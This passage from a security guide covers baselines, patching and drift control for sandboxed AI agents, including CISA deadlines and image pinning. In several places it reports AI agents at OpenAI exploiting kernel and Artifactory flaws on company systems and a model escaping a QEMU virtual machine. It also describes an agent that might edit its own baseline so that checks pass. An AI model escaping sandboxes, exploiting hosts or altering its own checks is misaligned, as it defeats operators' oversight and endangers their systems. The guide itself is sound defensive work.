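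Agent Sandbox manages pods but leaves isolation to gVisor or Kata Containers. The first example in its overview specifies neither, so on a cluster with ordinary defaults it would start an ordinary container. The project's admission policy prevents this by rejecting any Sandbox that does not specify gVisor. The policy also requires two scheduling fields specific to Google's managed Kubernetes service, so a company on another cloud has to edit it.

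The project's policy and the restricted standard don't match. The project's example of a conforming sandbox has no seccomp profile and does not forbid privilege escalation. In a namespace that enforces the restricted standard, the API server would accept the Sandbox object and then reject its pod. The company should write its template to satisfy both sets of rules. When a sandbox comes from a claim, the rejection appears only in the controller's log, so someone has to watch that log.

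Since version 0.2.1, Agent Sandbox templates without a network policy have blocked the cluster's internal addresses, the company's private network and the metadata address by default, according to the release notes. The notes do not list the public internet among the blocked destinations, so the support agent's template should explicitly deny all outbound traffic.

Choosing a sandbox runtime has become easier during 2026. Google's managed version of Agent Sandbox, which uses gVisor, became generally available in May (Royal and Hockin, 2026, *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*). On Microsoft's service, a template can select a Kata virtual machine with one field, and Agent Sandbox provides a worked example. In October, Podala Narasimha still listed Amazon's EKS as the only one of the three services without a managed option.

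Amazon has since added one, called Nitro Sandboxes, which gives each selected pod its own virtual machine and kernel. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that there is no extra charge and that the virtual machine runs beside the rented server instead of inside it, which avoids nested virtualization. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists the drawbacks as no direct access to graphics processors, at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the computing power on servers that run two threads per core. None of these would matter for a tool that occasionally reads log files.

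### Comparison with a published reference architecture

Podala Narasimha's reference architecture from October 2026 covers agents that administer a Kubernetes cluster, for example by restarting a failing service. Such an agent can do far more damage than one that saves drafts. Both designs still give each tool server its own identity and credentials, deny outbound connections by default, run generated code in a short-lived sandbox, and give the agent no route to the Kubernetes API server. This agreement only modestly supports either design, because Podala Narasimha leaves measurements and attack tests to future work.

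The largest difference is a gateway between the agent and its tools. It authenticates the agent and the user, and checks each call's arguments before passing it on. It can also exchange the user's credential for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent, so that the agent cannot exceed the user's rights. This would fix the weakness in the ticket tool. For one agent with three tools, a key per ticket fixes the same weakness with less software. A company with twenty agents that share tools would probably want the gateway, since it would otherwise have to repeat the checks in many places.

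The gateway also stores a checksum of each tool's description and blocks a tool whose description changes. The support agent doesn't need this check because the company writes its own tools and pins their images by digest. It would need the check for a tool on someone else's server.

Podala Narasimha also splits the agent in two. One part reads untrusted text and has only read-only tools, while the other plans actions and receives only the first part's summary. This suits an agent that can change live systems, but Podala Narasimha acknowledges that the split loses nuance, and a support reply depends on the details of the customer's message. The support agent can do without the split because a person checks every draft, but an agent that issued refunds should probably have it.

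The reference architecture's sample network policy lets the agent look up any DNS name, so a misled agent could leak data through the lookups. The support agent's harness needs to look up only the model's hostname, so its policy should allow no others. The architecture also treats the host's kernel as trusted and gives no settings for the host's services or modules. The support agent's table includes those settings.

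Its sample sandbox uses v1alpha1 of Agent Sandbox's interface, which the project replaced with v1beta1 in the 0.5.0 release candidate. The sample also lacks the scheduling fields that the project's admission policy requires, so the policy would reject it. A company that copies the sample has to update the version and add the missing fields.

The comparison also shows that the support agent's table sets no limit on how often the agent may act. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. The support agent could search the documents hundreds of times for an answer that isn't there, and no setting in the table would stop it. The harness should stop after, say, 20 tool calls or one saved draft per ticket and pass the ticket to a person. The company also needs a rehearsed shutdown procedure that revokes the agent's keys, blocks its network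 access and stops its pods.

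## Keeping a baseline current

The support agent's baseline starts to go out of date as soon as the company finishes testing it. This happens in three ways, and each needs its own remedy.

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone finds a flaw in the software | A library in the `read-ticket` image turns out to have a serious bug | Install the fix quickly, or switch off the feature until a fix exists |
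| The system drifts | An administrator opens a port during an outage and forgets to close it | Replace machines from an approved image and check them on a schedule |
| The agent's work changes | The company moves its documents to a new index, but the key to the old one still works | Review what the agent needs and remove what it no longer uses |

### Counting the days until a fix takes effect

A fix protects a system only when the running software includes it. Once developers have published a fix, the time a system stays exposed is the sum of four delays:

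*exposure = fix to package + package to rebuilt image + image to running system + wait for a reboot*

The Linux distribution controls the first delay, because it has to package the developers' fix. The second depends on how often the team rebuilds its images. The third covers testing and the time until old containers shut down. The fourth normally applies only to the host's kernel, which stays in memory until the machine restarts.

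A fix can arrive at any point between two rebuilds, so the average wait is half the interval, or 3.5 days for weekly rebuilds and half a day for nightly ones. Suppose the distribution takes two days, and testing and replacing containers take another day. The last column shows a host that installs new kernel packages every night but restarts only every 30 days.

| Average delay in days | Library in the image, weekly rebuild | Library in the image, nightly rebuild | Host kernel, monthly restart |
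| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix to package | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Package to rebuilt image, or to installation on the host | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Image to running system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait for a reboot | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |

Nightly rebuilds also cut the worst case for the library from 10 days to 4. They don't help with the host's kernel, but restarting the host weekly would cut the kernel's average from 17.5 days to 6. A virtual machine's guest kernel is easier to update because the new one takes effect when the next agent's machine starts.

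Whether three days matter depends on how fast attackers move, and the published figures vary widely. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports on data from the security company Rapid7. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an adviser at another company, Recorded Future, who puts the average time to exploitation at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025. But KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. That figure comes from VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws.

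These companies probably count different sets of flaws, so their figures shouldn't be averaged, but both year-to-year comparisons show attackers getting faster. If the shorter times are right, the three days that nightly rebuilds save fall in the period when most attacks begin. Even a nightly rebuild is too slow for an attack on the first day, so the team also needs a way to start a rebuild immediately and to switch off the affected feature.

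The sum also leaves out any time when a flaw is public but has no fix, which may become more common. Since 26 October, the project behind curl, a download program found in many images, has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to KIberblick. Its maintainer was receiving a wave of reports, many from researchers using AI tools, and hopes that more people will help assess and fix the flaws.

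### Slow-moving distributions

Many servers run distributions, such as Debian's stable release, Ubuntu's long-term releases and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, that keep the same version of each program for years and add security fixes to it. Their updates rarely break anything, which makes it safer to install them automatically every night. But fixes can take time to arrive, because the distribution often has to adapt them to an older version of the program.

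Ubuntu's patch for Copy Fail took more than four weeks. If a library fix took 28 days to become a package, nightly rebuilds would reduce the average exposure only from 32.5 days to 29.5. The owner would gain much more by choosing a distribution with a record of patching the kernel promptly, at least for the hosts, and by blocking unused features in advance.

Scanners can also raise false alarms on slow-moving distributions. A patched program keeps its old version number, so a scanner that compares it with the developers' latest release may report a flaw that the distribution has already fixed. The scanner should use the distribution's own security data.

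A new kind of stopgap may help when a patch or restart has to wait. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) reports that the two companies released Shirudo in November, an open-source program that blocks attacks on a flaw without interrupting the service. Its AI-written "shields" run through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. A shield doesn't fix the flaw, so a baseline that allows one should still set a date for the patch and the restart.

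### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, KIberblick reports. Another count was 97,664, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Microsoft alone fixed about 1,090 flaws in November, according to Otto (2026) in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*.

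VulnCheck lists 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, only about 1.4% of the total. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* described a forecast that the number of flaws needing fast action would stay flat even as the total surged. The total has since far exceeded 66,000. VulnCheck says the exploited share has been stable, so the number of exploited flaws has grown with the total.

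The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use any particular flaw. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones. One reason is that more organisations can now issue official flaw numbers, which raises the published count without affecting the exploited count.

The percentage also doesn't help an owner choose what to patch first. In Microsoft's November analysis of real attacks, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that exploitation is concentrated in a small group of high-impact flaws. They recommend ranking flaws by the likelihood of exploitation, the system's exposure and how much damage an attacker could do from there (the "blast radius"). Abdullahi (2026) similarly argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that severity scores are not enough.

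By those standards, a kernel flaw that grants root access on a host running 30 agents ranks near the top, because every agent with a command line can reach the kernel and all 30 containers depend on it. Flaws that a scanner attributes to kernel header files in a container rank near the bottom.

### The US list and its deadlines

Until this year, federal agencies had to fix most flaws newly added to CISA's public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue within 14 days. On 10 June, CISA (2026) replaced that rule with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

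The new deadlines depend on whether outsiders can reach the system over the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives total control of the system. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw, so an agency has to work out only the first. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out the resulting deadlines.

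| Answers | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Listed, and gives total control | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| Unlisted, but exposed, automatable and gives total control | 3 days |
| Most other listed flaws, and some risky unlisted ones | 14 days |
| Lower risk, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed system | 60 days |
| No to all four | The next scheduled upgrade |

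According to CIQ's *Three days to remediate*, the countdown starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a system, whichever comes first, even if no patch is available. An agency could therefore miss a three-day deadline because its distribution was slow to release a patch.

Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is applying matching rules to its providers from the same day, with a grace period until March. It says the monthly scans that most providers relied on are insufficient, and tells providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise. That assumption is sensible for anyone running agents.

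CISA's first question works poorly for agents. An agent's host usually counts as unexposed because it has no public internet address. But the agent reads web pages and emails from strangers and runs commands on that host. In July 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*, agents at OpenAI used an already public kernel flaw on the company's own systems, so prompt patching now matters inside the sandbox too. An owner who uses CISA's scheme should count anything an agent's code can reach as exposed.

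The list can also be late. SIRP's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the public record of that kernel flaw to 4 July, 15 days before the agents used it. The record describes the flaw as resolved, so a fix already existed. On the average figures above, a host that restarts monthly would still have been exposed after 15 days. CISA listed the flaw on 27 August, 54 days after the record appeared, and asked for patches by 30 August.

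Some exploited flaws reach CISA's list very late or never. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers that VulnCheck set up to attract attacks on a medical records program. Attackers began using five new flaws within a day of their official numbering on 8 November, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. On 4 December, none of the program's flaws was on CISA's list. VulnCheck publishes a competing list, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the dates are easy to check. An owner should act at once when a flaw is listed, and should never delay a fix because a flaw is unlisted.

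### Patching everything or patching by exposure

The case for ranking flaws is that teams can't keep up with all of them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If that is typical, ranking frees a lot of time for urgent patches.

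Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The rule for listed flaws that give total control supports his first point because it applies even to systems that aren't exposed, so a root flaw in the kernel qualifies as soon as CISA lists it.

Another problem with ranking, which matters more with agents, is that it considers flaws one at a time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that the agents in the July incident combined several weaknesses, including unknown flaws and leaked passwords. A flaw that looks minor alone may complete such a chain, and a score based only on that flaw won't reflect this risk.

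Patching everything quickly has risks too. A rushed update can break working software, as Docker's first block for Copy Fail did to 32-bit programs. A fast update process can also spread a malicious release before anyone notices. The distribution's signed security fixes are reasonably safe to install every night. New releases from open registries, where almost anyone can publish, are better delayed a few days unless they fix a known flaw.

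The choice depends mostly on how much work an update takes. Rebuilding an image takes a few minutes of computing and a test run, which may be less work than deciding whether each flaw matters. A team with good automated tests should therefore put every available security fix into its images every night. It then needs no separate process for CISA's lowest category, flaws that can wait for the next upgrade.

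Restarting a host interrupts every agent on it, so ranking flaws by severity makes more sense there. A reasonable rule is to restart within three days for any flaw that could let an agent become root or escape its container or virtual machine, and weekly for everything else. OpenAI found 948 kernel flaws, so such restarts will probably be frequent for some time. A team can make them less disruptive by keeping a spare host, starting new sessions on it and restarting the old host when its last session ends.

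### Replacing machines instead of repairing them

Most drift begins with a reasonable repair that nobody records. For example, a tool fails at night, and an administrator logs in and loosens a setting to get it working again. After a year of such repairs, two hosts with the same baseline may behave differently.

NIST's rule for containers is to change the image and replace whatever runs from it, and this works for hosts too. Replacing a container or host deletes any undocumented changes to it, so drift lasts no longer than the container or host does. An agent's container may last a few minutes, but a host may run for months unless the team sets a maximum age, such as 30 days.

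Updating a product does not always update the machines it has already created. For example, NVIDIA tells NemoClaw users to rebuild existing sandboxes after an update so that new file permissions take effect.

Replacing a machine also deletes any evidence of a break-in stored on it. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance advises agencies to save the contents of memory and other short-lived data before they patch, and to do both within 24 hours of the listing, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. An agent's container may be gone long before then, so the team has to send its logs to another machine while it runs and needs a way to pause and copy a suspicious container before anything deletes it.

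### Pinning and updating

The support agent's baseline pins each image by digest, so the image that runs is always the one the company reviewed.

Pinning preserves an image's flaws, so one that passed review in March will still have the same flaws in December and will pass every digest check. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a 399-day-old version of Firecracker in E2B's default installation, which shows how long a pinned version can go without attention.

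The team can get both benefits if software changes the pin every night and keeps a record:

1. A build job collects the newest approved packages and builds an image.
2. The job runs the tests that must succeed and the tests that must fail.
3. If all of them give the right result, the job writes the new digest into the deployment file.
4. New sessions use the new digest, and the team can return to the previous one if something breaks.
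5. The cluster refuses any image older than, say, 14 days.

The last step matters because the build job may fail for weeks without anyone noticing. With an age limit, the failure eventually stops the agents and somebody investigates. The limit should give the team enough time to repair the job before the agents stop, and an alert should go out after the second failed night.

A rebuild can also succeed without updating anything, because build software often reuses saved results from earlier runs and the image usually starts from a base image pinned to its own digest. The team has to update that digest as well, and the job should confirm that the finished image contains the current package versions.

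### Scheduled checks and exceptions that expire

Hosts run longer than containers, so they need regular checks. A daily scan can compare each host's services, open ports and blocked modules with the baseline. It should also compare the running kernel, which `uname -r` displays, with the newest one installed. A scanner that reads only the package list will pass a host that has installed a kernel patch but has not yet restarted.

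Since the July incident, OpenAI has used AI models to search its systems for wrong settings, excessive permissions and unintended connections, Help Net Security reports. Such a search could find problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist. OpenAI advises other organisations to begin with read-only scans. That advice applies strongly to baselines, because a checking agent that can also change settings is another source of drift.

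Some departures from the baseline are justified, and a short record keeps them from looking like drift. Suppose a coding agent's builds fail at a limit of 100 processes:

```yaml
system: build-agent
setting: pids-limit
baseline: 100
allowed: 300
reason: parallel builds fail at 100
accepted_by: platform lead
expires: 2027-01-31
```

The scanner reads the record and passes the higher limit until 31 January. After that date it reports a failure, and someone has to renew the exception, fix the build or change the baseline. Without an expiry date, the exception would probably last as long as the agent, because a higher limit causes no problems that would prompt a review. If many systems need the same exception, the baseline is probably wrong.

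If a hundred exceptions expire on the same day, people will renew them all without reading them. Expiry periods should vary with risk, for example a month for a risky exception and a year for a harmless one. No exception should allow settings that undo the rest of a container's restrictions, such as privileged mode.

### Keeping the baseline out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own baseline can make every check pass, even without a hostile motive. For example, an agent trying to finish a build may raise a limit in the baseline file because an error message mentions that limit. A scanner that compares the system with that file will then find no difference.

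In NVIDIA's sandbox, the agent can edit its personal shell start-up files, but the file with the sandbox's proxy settings is read-only. The agent could still tell its own programs to ignore the proxy, but this does little harm because OpenShell enforces the network rules from outside the sandbox.

Coding agents make this harder because many projects keep the container image description in the same repository as the source code. An agent with permission to edit that repository could add a program to the next image it runs in. The image description, the list of digests, the exception records and the checking scripts should therefore be in a separate repository that the agent can't change, or at least a person should have to approve every edit to them.

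The same applies to the store that packages come from. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing an organisation's software packages. If agents and the build job share such a store, an agent that takes it over could alter the packages that go into everyone's next image. A separate store for the build job takes some disk space and administration, but it is worth it for any team whose agents run code.

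### When the task, the tools or the model change

An unreviewed baseline only grows, because people ask for a new permission when an agent fails without it but don't complain when an agent keeps one it no longer uses. The simplest remedy is to review the whole baseline whenever someone adds to it.

When the support company moves its documents to a new index, for instance, `search-docs` needs a new destination and a new key. Whoever adds them should also compare everything the baseline allows with the logs since the last review. The old index will have had no traffic since the move, so the baseline no longer needs its address or key. The company should revoke the key as well as delete it from the image. If a function doesn't appear in the logs but a permitted task needs it once a year, the reviewer should keep it and record the task.

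After the removal, the company reruns both sets of tests and gives the baseline a new version number. It can restore the old version in minutes if a draft fails, which makes it easier to remove things when the evidence is good but not certain.

A new model should trigger the same review even if the tools stay the same, since it may use installed programs that the old model didn't. A boundary can also fail against a more capable model, as when OpenAI's security model escaped from a QEMU virtual machine in the Trail of Bits test. The baseline should name the exact model version where the provider offers fixed versions, because otherwise the provider can change the model without the company's approval.

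### Revisions from CIS and the Defense Department

The published documents that a baseline draws on also change. CIS announces updates to its Benchmarks every month. The 3 November update, which followed the one on 6 October, included Benchmarks for Docker and Kubernetes, which both matter for agents, and for Microsoft, AWS and NGINX products. The Defense Department normally releases revised STIGs every quarter, each with a version and release number.

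After the November update, the support company needs to check whether its baseline cites the older Docker or Kubernetes Benchmark. If it does, someone reads the list of changes and runs both versions of the scan on the same test machine. Any difference between the results must come from the new Benchmark, because the machine has not changed. Without that comparison, the company could mistake a sudden drop in the pass rate for drift.

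The company then adopts each change or records why it doesn't apply, and sets a date for switching to the new version. A month is usually soon enough, since a revised Benchmark mostly improves general settings. For an urgent flaw, the team adds a temporary rule to the baseline right away, such as one blocking a kernel module, and checks at the next revision whether CIS or the Defense Department now covers the flaw.
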